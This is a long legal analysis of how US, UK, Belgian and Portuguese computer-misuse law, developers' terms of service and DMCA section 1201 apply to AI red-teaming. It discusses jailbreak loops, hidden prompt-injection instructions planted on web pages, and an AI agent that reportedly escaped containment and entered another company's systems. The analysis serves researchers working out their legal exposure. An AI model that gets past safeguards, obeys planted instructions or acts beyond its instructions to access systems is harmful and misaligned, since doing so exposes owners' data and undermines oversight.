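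Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce a model's safeguards, including the risks they considered, the containment they relied on and who approved the decision. Such a record can show that a company took care, but also that it knew of the danger, so it helps only companies that act on the risks they record.

### Civil claims

The victims could sue under the CFAA, and an intrusion on this scale would easily cost more than $5,000 to investigate. Cohen and colleagues suggest claims based on recklessness or on harm that the developer should have foreseen. However, only people harmed by a violation of the act can sue under it, so a plaintiff would also have to prove intentional access, though to the lower civil standard of proof.

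An ordinary negligence claim under state law seems a better fit. The victim would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care to contain software it was using to practise break-ins, but not that anyone intended the escape. Although courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses in negligence cases, such a claim could still be the most realistic option for an organization whose systems an agent entered by accident.

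### Executive Order 14409 and the official response

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, about a month before the Hugging Face breach. Cohen and colleagues report that section 4 directs the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who uses AI to illegally access or damage a computer. That includes using AI agents to unlawfully obtain data that someone later uses for a crime.

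An executive order cannot change the elements of an offence, and this one applies to access that is already illegal. But it may change which cases prosecutors pursue, because a researcher whose automated test would once have seemed too minor to charge now belongs to a category the President has singled out. Prosecutors must still prove intent, so the order does not help them when an agent acted against its instructions.

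Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was responsible. When OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent". His belief would not prevent a prosecution, because the CFAA does not require malice and prosecutors decide whether to charge. But a victim who takes that view makes a poor witness for the government.

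Twenty-six members of the House of Representatives, seven of them Republicans, launched a caucus on AI safety on November 19. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the caucus's founders cited the OpenAI and Anthropic breaches and plan to promote legislation on responding quickly to AI security incidents.

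## Unauthorised access in the United Kingdom and defences elsewhere

American courts have narrowed the CFAA largely by asking whether a tester got past a barrier. That argument is less useful in Britain, where the main anti-hacking law, the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* (CMA), depends on consent and doesn't require a barrier. Parliament passed it after two men got into electronic mailboxes, including the Duke of Edinburgh's, and the courts overturned their forgery convictions. The Act has no defence for researchers. The government has promised one, but the version journalists have described would cover very few people and almost no AI testing.

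### What the Act forbids

Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data in any computer, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years. The access need not succeed, and the person need not have a particular file or machine in mind, so the section applies to using software that probes every address it finds as well as to attacking one chosen server.

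Section 17 of the Act defines "access" very broadly. It includes altering, erasing, copying or moving a program or data, using it, or having it output, for instance on a screen. Running a program counts as using it. Every prompt typed into a chatbot makes the owner's computer run the model, so even a harmless prompt is access. The American debate about whether a jailbroken answer comes from a closed area of the system hardly arises, because access to the model itself is enough.

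Under section 17, access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control "access of the kind in question" to the program or data and has no consent from anyone who is. The wording requires consent from only one entitled person, whereas in *Power Ventures* the company needed permission from both Facebook and its users. The insurer in the vendor scan can therefore authorise access to its own documents without asking everyone else who controls them, but it cannot authorise attacks on the developer's model.

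Section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* deals with disruption and carries up to ten years. It applies to someone who does an act in relation to a computer, knows that the act is unauthorized, and either intends to cause one of these effects or is reckless about causing it:

- impairing the operation of a computer;
- preventing or hindering access to a program or data;
- impairing the operation of a program or the reliability of data.

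A temporary effect is enough, and "act" includes a series of acts. Consent must come from someone who has responsibility for the computer and is entitled to decide whether the act may be done. For a chatbot in the cloud, that probably includes the cloud host.

MacEwan (2008) recounts in *The Computer Misuse Act 1990* that the bill that rewrote section 3 at first covered only intentional impairment, and that recklessness was added in committee in July 2006. The European agreements that Britain was implementing required states to criminalise only intentional acts. They also referred to "serious" hindering, but section 3 does not include the word "serious". MacEwan feared that some questionable prosecutions would result.

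The offences in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 (CMA) apply across borders. A researcher in London who attacks a chatbot on an American server can be guilty, and so can someone abroad who attacks a server in Britain.

### Good motives and the Cuthbert case

In their textbook chapter *Computer misuse offences*, Ormerod and Laird (2021) write that a hacker with "no sinister purpose" still commits the section 1 offence. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, wanted to deter people who might go on to commit fraud or whose skills criminals might use. Ormerod and Laird find these reasons unconvincing, since the law already punishes the later crimes. They find the cost to the owner a stronger reason, since the owner may have to investigate and repair a system even if the intruder only looked around. In one case the Commission cited, restoring a system took 10,000 hours of skilled work.

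The case of Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant in London, shows how little motive counts. At the end of 2004 he gave £30 through a website collecting for victims of the Indian Ocean tsunami. When no confirmation appeared, he worried that the site was a fake set up to steal card details. He added "../../../" to its web address, a well-known way to check whether a server will let a visitor reach files outside its public folders. The server did not, but the request set off an alarm. In October 2005 a London magistrates' court convicted him under section 1, fined him £400 and ordered him to pay £600 in costs.

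According to the Society for Computers and Law's *Computer Misuse Prosecutions*, the defence asked the judge to consider Cuthbert's motive, but the judge kept to the strict wording of the Act. That wording left little choice, because Cuthbert had caused a computer to perform a function, he meant to see whether he could reach files that the site had not offered him, and the judge was satisfied that he knew he had no permission. An automated tester may send thousands of requests like his in an evening.

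Motive can still influence whether prosecutors bring a case. Prosecutions were rare in the Act's early years. By MacEwan's figures, magistrates' courts in England and Wales dealt with 214 defendants between 1990 and 2006, of whom 161 were found guilty. Researchers complain that prosecutors' restraint is a poor basis for a business. One researcher, whose company works with the police, admitted to a senior officer having entered a criminal's network. The officer replied that the Crown Prosecution Service would take the public interest into account, which an insurer is unlikely to accept as a guarantee.

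### Two police officers and a credit analyst

The Act does not define how specific an owner's consent must be. In *DPP v Bignell*, a married couple, both police officers, had computer operators search the Police National Computer six times for private reasons. The officers knew that the commissioner allowed only police use, and they misled the operators about why they were asking. In 1997 the Divisional Court, part of the High Court, upheld a decision to quash their convictions. It distinguished breaking into a computer from misusing its data, and held that the couple had authority to access this kind of data.

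The US Supreme Court reached a similar decision about Sergeant Van Buren 24 years later, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had already rejected the English ruling's reasoning in 1999 in *Allison*, an extradition case. A credit analyst at American Express in Florida was authorized to open the accounts she was working on, but the system also let her open others. She did so, and passed on details that her accomplices used to forge credit cards and obtain large sums of money.

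SCL's law report *RE Allison; v Bow Street Magistrates’ Court, Ex Parte Allison* (1999) summarizes the decision as holding that permission to access one piece of data is not permission to access other data of the same kind. The analyst's access to those accounts was unauthorized, even though her login worked on them, because nobody entitled to give her permission had done so, and she knew it.

The Lords still thought the result in *Bignell* was "probably right" because, on one view of the facts, the operators had made the searches and were authorized to answer requests from police officers. MacEwan objects that the operators were innocent agents, people who unknowingly carry out a crime for the real offender. On his reading, *Allison* supports convicting officers who search the database themselves for private reasons. If so, Van Buren would probably have been guilty in England.

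For an AI tester, this means that an owner may be able to limit consent with a written rule alone. The legal scholar J. C. Smith, criticizing *Bignell*, argued that a guest who may enter a study to read the books has no permission to go in and drink the sherry. The dissenters in *Van Buren* reasoned similarly about land, but the majority ruled the other way.

### Five million emails, or half a million

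The owner of a public chatbot implicitly consents to receiving messages, but seldom lists every kind that is unwelcome. The best guide to this implied consent is the High Court's *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006). David Lennon was 16 when the insurer Domestic & General dismissed him in December 2003. At the end of January, he used a program called Avalanche, set to "mail until stopped", to bombard the company with emails. Most appeared to come from its human resources manager. The judgment says there were about 5 million emails in one paragraph and half a million in others.

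Lennon's lawyer argued that an email server exists to receive emails, so the company had consented to each one. The trial judge agreed that Lennon had no case to answer. On appeal, Mr Justice Jack accepted that anyone who runs such a server normally consents to receiving email, much as a householder consents to visitors walking up the path. But he said a householder does not consent to a burglar on the path, or to having the letter box choked with rubbish, and the company had not consented to emails whose purpose was to interrupt its system.

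Lennon's lawyer also argued that if the first email was lawful and the last was not, there was no clear point at which the crime began. An automated tester might try the same argument. Mr Justice Jack answered that the court should judge the conduct as a whole, because Lennon had the same purpose from the beginning and sent all the emails by starting the program once. The other judge, Lord Justice Keene, distinguished messages that are merely unwanted from messages sent in a quantity and at a speed likely to overwhelm the server. An owner who does not block merely unwanted messages may have consented to them.

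The court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether Lennon knew that the emails were unauthorized. It suggested asking what answer he would have expected if he had requested permission to start Avalanche. Lennon then pleaded guilty and received a curfew. The case concerned an earlier version of section 3, which punished unauthorized changes to a computer's contents, but the current section 17 defines consent very similarly.

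The High Court also thought the emails were unauthorised because they gave a false name for the sender, though it left open whether a harmless joke sent under someone else's name would be unauthorised too. A tester who hides instructions in an email and signs it as the target's manager would probably face the same objection.

### The jailbreak loop in Britain

Suppose the researcher in the jailbreak loop works from London. Every prompt counts as access. The developer consented to some access by selling the researcher an account, but its terms forbid jailbreaking. Does that consent cover the jailbreak prompts?

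The researcher can rely on the words "of the kind in question", which the Lords in *Allison* read as referring to kinds of access, such as using a program or copying it. The developer has agreed that this customer may use this model. On that view, the ban on jailbreaks is a term of the contract, which a customer can break without committing a crime. The prosecutor would reply with the sherry and with *Lennon*, where the purpose of the messages took them outside the owner's consent. If the owner's express rule can limit consent at all, a ban on exactly this conduct clearly does so.

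The prosecutor's argument seems somewhat stronger in a British court than its equivalent would in an American one, because the CMA has no "gate" test for the researcher to rely on. The researcher's main protection is therefore that the prosecution must prove they knew the access was unauthorised. A researcher who honestly believes that the developer welcomes such tests does not know this. The High Court's suggestion in *Lennon* is useful here, which is to consider what the developer would have said if the researcher had asked for permission. A developer that has publicly invited this type of jailbreak research would probably have said yes, but a researcher whose account the developer has already closed for the same thing can hardly claim to have expected permission.

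Heavy traffic can fall under section 3. A loop running at 40 prompts a minute for 48 hours would send 115,200 prompts. A large developer might not notice, but the same loop could slow a small company's chatbot for its customers, and an hour of that could count as hindering access. The researcher need not intend this, because recklessness is enough. In English criminal law, recklessness generally means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it, so a researcher who sees replies slowing down and error messages multiplying but leaves the loop running risks liability. Under the CFAA, a customer with authorized access commits the equivalent offence only if they intend the damage.

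Section 3 still requires the researcher to know that the act is unauthorised. The owner's published request limit is good evidence of consent to a volume well below it, though not to the content of the requests. The software should also slow down or stop automatically when the target shows signs of overload.

A prosecutor could argue, more ambitiously, that a jailbreak impairs the operation of a program because the model no longer refuses what it should, and that temporary impairment is enough for the offence. But jailbreaking seems a poor fit for an offence with a maximum sentence of ten years, because the model still works normally for everyone else and answers the jailbreaker by the same process it uses for any other prompt.

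### Testing through someone else's computer

The CMA may be stricter on indirect testing than American law. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit decided that the user accessed Amazon, since Perplexity's servers only sent directions to the user's browser. Section 1 of the CMA applies to anyone who "causes a computer to perform any function" with the necessary intent, and the computer can be anyone's. A testing company whose servers direct a program on the insurer's machine arguably causes that machine to act. An installed testing service would therefore give the company less protection in Britain, unless the chatbot's owner has consented.

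The planted page raises the same problem as the Bignells' requests to their operators. The researcher asks an agent to do something, and the agent has its user's permission to use the user's computer. If the Lords were right about the operators, the researcher might argue that the access was authorised. But the comparison is weak, because the operators were people with a duty to check each request, whereas an agent is software that the researcher intends the hidden text to make act. As under the CFAA, the risk is much greater if the hidden text makes agents open private files than if it makes them do something trivial.

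### The promised defence

Since 2020, the CyberUp Campaign, which security companies support, has pressed for a statutory defence, a provision in law that requires a court to acquit anyone who meets its conditions. In its *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill submission* (2026), the campaign argues that the CMA criminalizes vulnerability research and gathering intelligence about attackers. One amendment proposed to Parliament would have protected anyone who proved that their actions were necessary to detect or prevent crime, or justified in the public interest.

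Ministers resisted reform for years. In January 2025 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, rejected amendments, saying they could create a loophole for criminals, according to the timeline in Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a defence for researchers who "meet certain safeguards". The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's plans for new laws, included reform of the CMA in a National Security Bill. The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul* reported that the government had not yet published a draft and expected to introduce the bill later that year.

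The following week, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported, citing people briefed on the plans, that the safeguards would limit the defence to researchers prosecuted for scanning internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to do the work themselves, without directing anyone else to do it, and stop as soon as they identified a flaw. They would also have to be British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, the field's professional body. Officials said that about 300 people had this accreditation, or some 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 who work in the industry.

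Critics told The Record that these terms would protect very little useful work. Commercial services such as Shodan and Censys already scan the internet continuously from outside Britain. A researcher who must stop after finding a flaw cannot confirm that it is real, and owners routinely want proof before they act. The accreditation rule would leave out most academics, hobbyists and bounty hunters. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, said it would "criminalise the individual, not the act."

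The government worries that a broad defence would give malicious hackers legal cover. The Home Office said its bill would balance support for legitimate research against national security, and that it was still refining the proposal. The worry is reasonable, since an intruder who is caught can easily claim to have been doing research. But it is a better reason to set conditions on conduct, such as prompt reporting and no copying of data, than on nationality or professional status, since an accredited person can also cause harm. The critics say no country with a less restrictive law has reported that the law made it harder to prosecute criminals.

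These terms come from unnamed sources, and the wording of any clause could differ. A National Security (State Threats) Bill was before Parliament in June, when the Home Office's *New powers to crack down on hostile foreign state organisations* (2026) announced measures against groups that act for foreign states. The similar name does not show that this bill contains the promised research defence. The *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, as in force on 10 September 2026, contained no such defence.

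The jailbreak loop would fail nearly every reported condition. Sending hostile prompts to a model is not scanning in the usual sense, and measuring a failure rate requires continuing long after the first dangerous answer. It is also unclear whether someone whose software writes and sends the attacks has conducted the test personally. The Record reports that the proposals had not addressed AI agents. Sabeen Malik of the security company Rapid7 told Computer Weekly that defenders need to run "agentic red-teaming" at machine speed. Rapid7 sells security products and would benefit if this were allowed, but attackers are not limited by such conditions.

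### Belgium and Portugal

In April 2026, CyberUp published a report on how other countries protect researchers and concluded that Britain was falling behind (SecurityBrief UK, *Campaign urges UK cyber law reform to back researchers*, 2026). The Netherlands relies on guidance to prosecutors and the United States on a Justice Department charging policy, neither of which changes the offence itself. Belgium and Portugal, by contrast, have put exemptions into statute.

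Belgium has allowed people to look for flaws without the owner's consent since February 2023, and it revised the conditions in its cybersecurity law of April 2024. Portugal added an exemption to its cybercrime law in December 2025. The table compares both countries' main conditions with the British plan.

| Condition | Britain, as reported in May 2026 | Belgium | Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Accredited British nationals | Anyone | Anyone |
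| Purpose | Not reported | No intent to defraud or cause harm | Only to find flaws and improve security by disclosing them, with no gain beyond normal professional pay |
| Methods | Scanning only | Whatever is necessary and proportionate to verify a flaw | Only what is necessary, without flooding, phishing, social engineering, password theft, malware or deliberate changes to data |
| On finding a flaw | Stop at once | Verify it, then report it to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre, briefly within 24 hours and fully within 72 | Report it immediately to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre |
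| Afterwards | Not reported | No publication without the centre's agreement | Keep any data confidential and delete it within 10 days of the repair |

Neither country's conditions require the tester to work by hand, so automation alone would not disqualify an AI test. The kind of flaw being tested for matters more, because both countries' rules accompany an EU cybersecurity directive that defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a digital product or service that a cyber threat can exploit. A prompt injection that makes a chatbot leak customers' records clearly fits this definition. Whether a jailbreak that produces bomb-making instructions fits is arguable, because nobody's data or computer is at risk, although the EU's definition of a cyber threat also mentions harm to other people. A chatbot that gives worse answers to one ethnic group probably has no "vulnerability" in this sense, so a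 bias audit would fall outside both exemptions.

Proportionality limits how many attempts a tester can make. Models are unpredictable, so showing that a weakness is real takes some repetition, perhaps a few dozen attempts. Thousands more, sent to calculate an exact failure rate, are harder to describe as necessary to verify the flaw. The Belgian deadline is also hard to meet when an automated test runs all weekend, since a flaw found on Friday night needs a first report by Saturday night. A researcher who plans to publish the results would need the Belgian centre's agreement first.

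Many jailbreaks work by telling the model a false story. A court would have to stretch Portugal's ban on social engineering to cover a lie told to software, because the term normally means deceiving people. A planted email that deceives both an employee and the employee's AI assistant would be much harder to defend.

A slow, automated search for prompt injections would therefore probably qualify in either country if the tester reported flaws quickly and took only the data needed to prove them, but the jailbreak loop as the researcher designed it probably would not. An exemption also protects against prosecution only in the country that made it. A Portuguese researcher who attacks a chatbot on a server in London could meet every condition of Portuguese law and still be guilty under the CMA.

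## Terms of service, account bans and copyright

A tester who has broken no anti-hacking law may still have broken a contract with the AI company. The company can close the tester's account the same day without going to court, and it can also sue. In the United States, copyright law separately forbids breaking certain digital locks, even by people who don't intend to copy anything.

### What four developers forbid

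Testing software usually reaches a model through an API, a connection for programs rather than people, and companies tend to sell API access on business terms. OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", which plainly covers jailbreaks. It also forbids them to get around rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer may send in a given time. Separate terms for individual users took effect on January 1, 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks company policy changes, detected a revision of those terms in March but found no substantive change.

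The table compares OpenAI's services agreement with the terms of three other developers.

| Document | Getting past safeguards | Automated use | Reverse engineering | Training other models on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, services agreement | Forbidden | Allowed through the API, within rate limits | Forbidden | Forbidden for competing models, with a narrow exception |
| Anthropic, consumer terms of October 8, 2025, and usage policy | Forbidden without prior authorization | Forbidden except through the API or with permission | Forbidden unless the law protects it | Forbidden for competing models |
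| Google, Terms of Service of May 22, 2024 | Forbidden outside Google's own testing programs | Forbidden where a site's machine-readable instructions exclude it | Forbidden for extracting trade secrets or other proprietary information | Forbidden for any machine-learning model |
| Meta, Llama 4 license of April 5, 2025, and usage policy | Forbidden | No limit, because users run the model themselves | No general ban | Allowed, but a model released to others must have a name that starts with "Llama" |

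Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) incorporate the company's usage policy, so a customer who accepts one accepts both.

The last column matters to anyone who trains attack software. Google's wording would cover both attack generators and judges trained on its models' answers. OpenAI prohibits only models that compete with its own products, and its *Business Terms* let customers train classifiers on the answers if they keep the classifiers in-house. A judge that labels answers as safe or unsafe is a classifier, but an attack generator is not, and it is debatable whether an attack generator competes with OpenAI.

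The same business terms forbid "model extraction or stealing attacks", in which someone collects enough of a model's answers to build a copy of it. The jailbreak loop has a different purpose, but it sends thousands of scripted questions and saves every answer, which could easily look like extraction to the staff who monitor accounts.

None of the four developers gives researchers a general right to test. Anthropic's exception requires researchers to ask first, and Google's requires them to join one of its programs. Under Google's separate policy on generative AI, from December 2024, the company may also make exceptions for scientific purposes at its discretion. Some companies also promise not to enforce their terms against certain researchers, subject to conditions.

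### What a company can do about a breach

The usual penalty is losing the account. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, Anthropic's safeguards team may warn a customer or slow, limit, suspend or end the customer's access on suspicion of a violation alone. Even a slowed account may prevent a researcher's automated test from finishing. If the company closes the account during the test, the researcher has an incomplete sample and no way to repeat the test.

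A deployer has more to lose because its own product depends on the developer's model, as the insurer's chatbot does in the vendor scan. OpenAI's business terms bar a customer from letting its users do what the terms forbid, so the insurer could be in breach because of what its testers type. A suspension would then leave its policyholders without the chatbot. Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, which apply to schools, similarly make the customer responsible for all activity under its account. This is a practical reason to get the developer's written answer before the scan starts, even if nobody thinks the scan is a crime.

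The company can also sue for breach of contract, but it would have to show that the tester accepted the terms, broke them and caused a loss. American courts generally award compensation for the loss, not punitive damages, and a researcher who paid for every answer has probably cost the developer little beyond the staff time spent investigating. Contracts bind only the people who agree to them, so the researcher who publishes the planted page has no contract with the visiting agents' developers, at least for that test.

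An injunction, a court order to stop, is a more serious threat than damages because a judge can punish anyone who disobeys it with fines or jail for contempt of court. An injunction can therefore give a rule in a company's terms the force of law. To get one, the company normally has to show harm that money cannot repair, and Amazon's evidence of such harm did not persuade the Ninth Circuit in the Perplexity case.

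### How hiQ won its appeal and lost the case

hiQ's victory at the Ninth Circuit in April 2022, over its collection of public profiles, did not settle whether it had broken its contract with LinkedIn. In November the trial judge ruled that it had, and on December 6 the two companies filed hiQ and LinkedIn's *Stipulation and Proposed Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022). hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000 and gave up its right to appeal. The court approved the deal two days later. By then hiQ was defunct, as Neuburger (2022), in *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case*, notes.

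National Law Review's *LinkedIn's Data Scraping Battle with hiQ Labs Ends with Proposed Judgment* lists several grounds for the judgment, including breach of LinkedIn's user agreement, trespass to chattels, misappropriation and violation of California's computer-access law. hiQ also accepted liability under the CFAA, partly because it had used fake accounts to reach password-protected pages, which were not at issue in the appeal. ZwillGen's *hiQ v. LinkedIn Wrapped Up* (2022) points out that these concessions set no precedent, because the parties agreed to them and no judge decided them. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel, in *What Recent Rulings in 'hiQ v. LinkedIn' and Other Cases Say*, also thinks the outcome leaves the narrow reading of the CFAA intact.

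The injunction had a greater effect than the money judgment because it required hiQ to stop collecting data from LinkedIn and to destroy the source code, data and algorithms it had built from the profiles. A similar order against an AI tester could cover saved transcripts, the library of working attacks and any generator trained on the developer's answers, which might be years of work.

The case is a limited guide for researchers because hiQ was a business selling what it collected, and a court would probably see less harm in a university group that reports its findings to the developer. But the case does show that a good defense to a hacking claim doesn't end a lawsuit, and that a small defendant may have to settle before a judge rules on the interesting legal questions.

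LinkedIn also obtained a penalty because hiQ had failed to preserve evidence. Testers face a similar risk because they often promise to erase their data soon after the final report. Once they have reason to expect a lawsuit, they should stop deleting data and ask a lawyer, even if the testing agreement requires deletion within 90 days.

### Digital locks

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, section 1201 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally bans circumventing, or getting around, the technological measures that keep people out of copyrighted works. Congress had films and music in mind, but software is also copyrighted, so the section covers encryption that controls access to a program.

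Under the statute, a measure controls access if, in its ordinary operation, a person needs information or a process authorized by the copyright owner, such as a decryption key, to gain access to the work. Circumventing the measure means decrypting the work, or otherwise avoiding, removing or disabling the measure, without the owner's authority. A tester can violate the statute without copying anything. A copyright owner can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving loss. Criminal penalties, up to five years in prison for a first offence, apply only to someone who acts willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain.

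Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. One exemption covers good-faith security research. It lets a researcher break the lock on a program to find or fix a security flaw if the program runs on a device the researcher lawfully acquired or if the computer's owner has agreed. The work must take place in a setting designed to avoid harm. The exemption does not protect researchers from other laws, including the CFAA.

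Suppose a company ships a small, encrypted language model inside a phone app, and two researchers each buy the phone and decrypt the model in the same way. The first is looking for a way to make the app leak stored passwords, and the exemption probably covers that work. The second wants to know whether the model gives worse advice to one ethnic group, and has probably broken section 1201.

### The 2024 request

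AI researchers tried to close that gap in the rulemaking that ended in October 2024 by seeking an exemption for research into whether AI systems are trustworthy. *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), by Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers, records an August 2024 meeting with the Copyright Office at which supporters said the exemption should not be limited to security or safety. The academics' representatives included Shayne Longpre, who had already documented the account bans.

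Supporters at the April hearing also included the firms OpenPolicy and Cranium AI, according to the transcript in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024). The opponents included AACS, the group behind the copy protection on Blu-ray discs. The Justice Department, some members of Congress and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises on these exemptions, wrote letters in favor of legal protection for AI research. The NTIA wanted an exemption modeled on the one for security research.

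The Office refused anyway. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from "third-party control of online platforms", not section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, told reporters that the telecommunications agency tends to look at policy, while the Office looks at what the statute authorizes it to do.

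That legal reasoning is hard to fault. Researchers mainly feared losing their accounts and being sued over terms of service, and an exemption from section 1201 would have prevented neither. The exemption would have helped the second researcher with the encrypted phone app, but most AI testing involves no encryption.

The refusal also gave researchers something useful. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that the Office named three common techniques that do not, on their own, violate section 1201:

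- using jailbreak prompts or prompt injections to get past a model's safeguards;
- opening a new account after a ban or suspension;
- getting around rate limits.

Harley Geiger, one of the Center's writers, founded the Hacking Policy Council, which had asked the Office for this clarification. The Center therefore has an interest in presenting the outcome as a win, but it cites the pages of the Register's recommendation it relies on and says that a clarification is weaker than an exemption. Courts can disagree with the Office about what the statute means.

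The list helps testers only under copyright law. Opening a new account after a ban is still risky under the CFAA. Getting around a rate limit breaks OpenAI's services agreement, and under Britain's Computer Misuse Act it could be evidence that the tester knew the owner had not agreed to the traffic. The first item is more helpful, because a defendant facing a copyright claim like the one OpenEvidence brought against Pathway can cite the Office in response.

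### The next rulemaking

The U.S. Copyright Office has begun its next review, which will produce exemptions for October 2027 to October 2030. On October 28, 2026, it proposed to renew every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which has to go through the full process again, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The exemption for security research is therefore likely to continue. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* also lists several exemptions for "jailbreaking", but the term there refers to removing software restrictions from phones, televisions and similar devices, not to prompting AI systems.

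It is less clear whether anyone has renewed the request for an AI research exemption. The Office sorted the petitions for new, expanded or contested exemptions into ten classes. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) mentions captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair. *Funimation Shutdown Fuels Push for DMCA Exemption to Legally Rip Anime Content* (Van der Sar) describes petitions to copy discs and streamed anime. Neither article mentions AI research, but neither lists all ten classes.

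On a different AI question, Gayed quotes the Office as saying that academics at nonprofit institutions who already have an exemption for text and data mining may use it to compile training data for AI models. That helps model developers more than red-teamers.

Supporters of new exemptions have until December 7 to file evidence, and opponents have until February 22, 2027. The deadline for new petitions passed in August, so if AI research is not among the ten classes, its supporters will probably have to wait for the review that sets the exemptions starting in 2030.

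### The local copy

Attacking downloaded weights on your own computer doesn't involve accessing someone else's. If the developer published the weights without encryption, there is also no access control to bypass, so section 1201 does not apply and the remaining legal question is what the license allows.

Licenses differ between models. Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that lets anyone run, change and share the software and does not restrict what they ask it. The license therefore permits running the jailbreak loop on these models and retraining them to remove their safeguards.

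Meta's Llama 4 license is stricter. Its usage policy forbids users from intentionally circumventing safety measures and makes no exception for researchers working on their own machines. Read literally, it forbids the red-teaming loop. If someone breaks the policy, Meta may end their license, and they must then stop using the model and delete it. Meta would seldom learn of a private test unless the researcher published a paper about it.

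What more Meta could do depends partly on whether copyright protects the weights. That is unsettled, because American copyright protects what people create and the weights are produced by a training program. If copyright protects them, someone who keeps using them after losing the license may be infringing it. If it doesn't, Meta has only a contract, which may not bind someone who got the files from a third party and never accepted the license.

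Testing a local copy is therefore lawful under a permissive license, and under Meta's license it is at worst a breach of contract with modest consequences. A model with a permissive license is the safer choice for researchers who can pick their target, especially if they plan to publish the attacks. Laws on content still apply to local testing, and in both the United States and Britain it can be a crime to create or possess some outputs, above all sexual images of children.

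If a test uses a commercial generator or judge, the provider's terms still apply, as they do in the vendor scan. Only a loop that runs entirely on the researcher's own computer avoids them.

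## Good faith as governments define it

The definition of good faith that federal prosecutors use comes from the copyright exemption for security research. On May 19, 2022, the US Justice Department adopted a policy against bringing CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy is *9-48.000*, the CFAA section of the department's manual for prosecutors, and it takes its definition from a recommendation the Register of Copyrights made in October 2021. Good faith matters mainly to testers who lack permission or whose permission turns out to be invalid, because someone with valid authorization has not committed the basic offence.

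### The three elements

Under the policy, a prosecutor should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant both intended and carried out good-faith security research. The definition has three elements:

- **Purpose.** The person accesses a computer "solely" to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability in good faith.
- **Harm avoidance.** The person works "in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public".
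- **Use of results.** The person uses the information "primarily" to promote the security or safety of that class of devices, machines or online services, or of the people who use them.

The purpose element is partly circular, since it defines good-faith research as good-faith testing. The policy's one example of bad faith is looking for security holes in order to extort the owners.

The word "designed" in the harm element suggests that prosecutors should consider the tester's plan as well as the outcome. For automated testing, the best evidence of careful design is probably a written plan with a request limit, test accounts and a rule that halts the software when personal data appears. In the planted-page test, keeping the hidden instruction trivial is almost the only way to design the test to avoid harm.

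The last element is more permissive. The word "primarily" allows for other benefits, such as an academic publication, and the results need not help the system the researcher attacked. Finding a weakness in one company's chatbot can meet this element if the researcher uses the finding to make chatbots in general safer.

### Four hard cases

Pay does not seem to disqualify a tester, since the definition does not mention it. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) welcomed the policy as clarity for penetration testers. Suppose the testing company in the vendor scan attacks the developer's model because it wrongly believes that the insurer's signature is enough. That looks like good faith, because the company's plan and logs would show a search for flaws and its report would go to people who could act on it. Someone who breaks into a chatbot uninvited and offers to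 explain the flaw for a fee is in much more danger, especially if the offer hints at consequences for refusing.

Competitors can also qualify, but it is harder for them. A company that extracts a rival's hidden system prompt to improve its own product has a purpose besides testing and uses the result for itself. If the same company confirmed a data leak with two test accounts, reported it and kept nothing, it could meet all three elements, even if it was pleased to find the flaw. A company's use of its results is easier to prove than its motive for testing.

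Research on bias probably falls outside the definition, as it does outside the Belgian and Portuguese exemptions, because unfair answers are not a "security flaw or vulnerability" in the ordinary sense. The mention of "safety" does not help much, because it describes how researchers must use their results, not what they may look for. A jailbreak that produces weapon-making instructions comes closer to fitting the definition, since it defeats a safeguard. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, HackerOne had pressed the department for guidance on AI. Its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, said that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

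The most difficult case is a researcher who publishes before the owner has fixed the flaw. Belgium and Portugal require prompt reports to the owner and a national authority, but the American definition requires neither a report nor a waiting period. An American prosecutor would have to argue that early publication made users less safe. That argument is strong against someone who releases a working attack on a live database the day after finding it, but weak against someone who warns the public in general terms after the owner has ignored two reports. With jailbreaks, waiting for a complete fix could mean never publishing, because developers can make models more resistant without making them immune.

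### Protection that does not depend on good faith

The policy also limits what prosecutors may treat as unauthorized access. These limits apply regardless of the tester's purpose and may help AI researchers more than the definition does.

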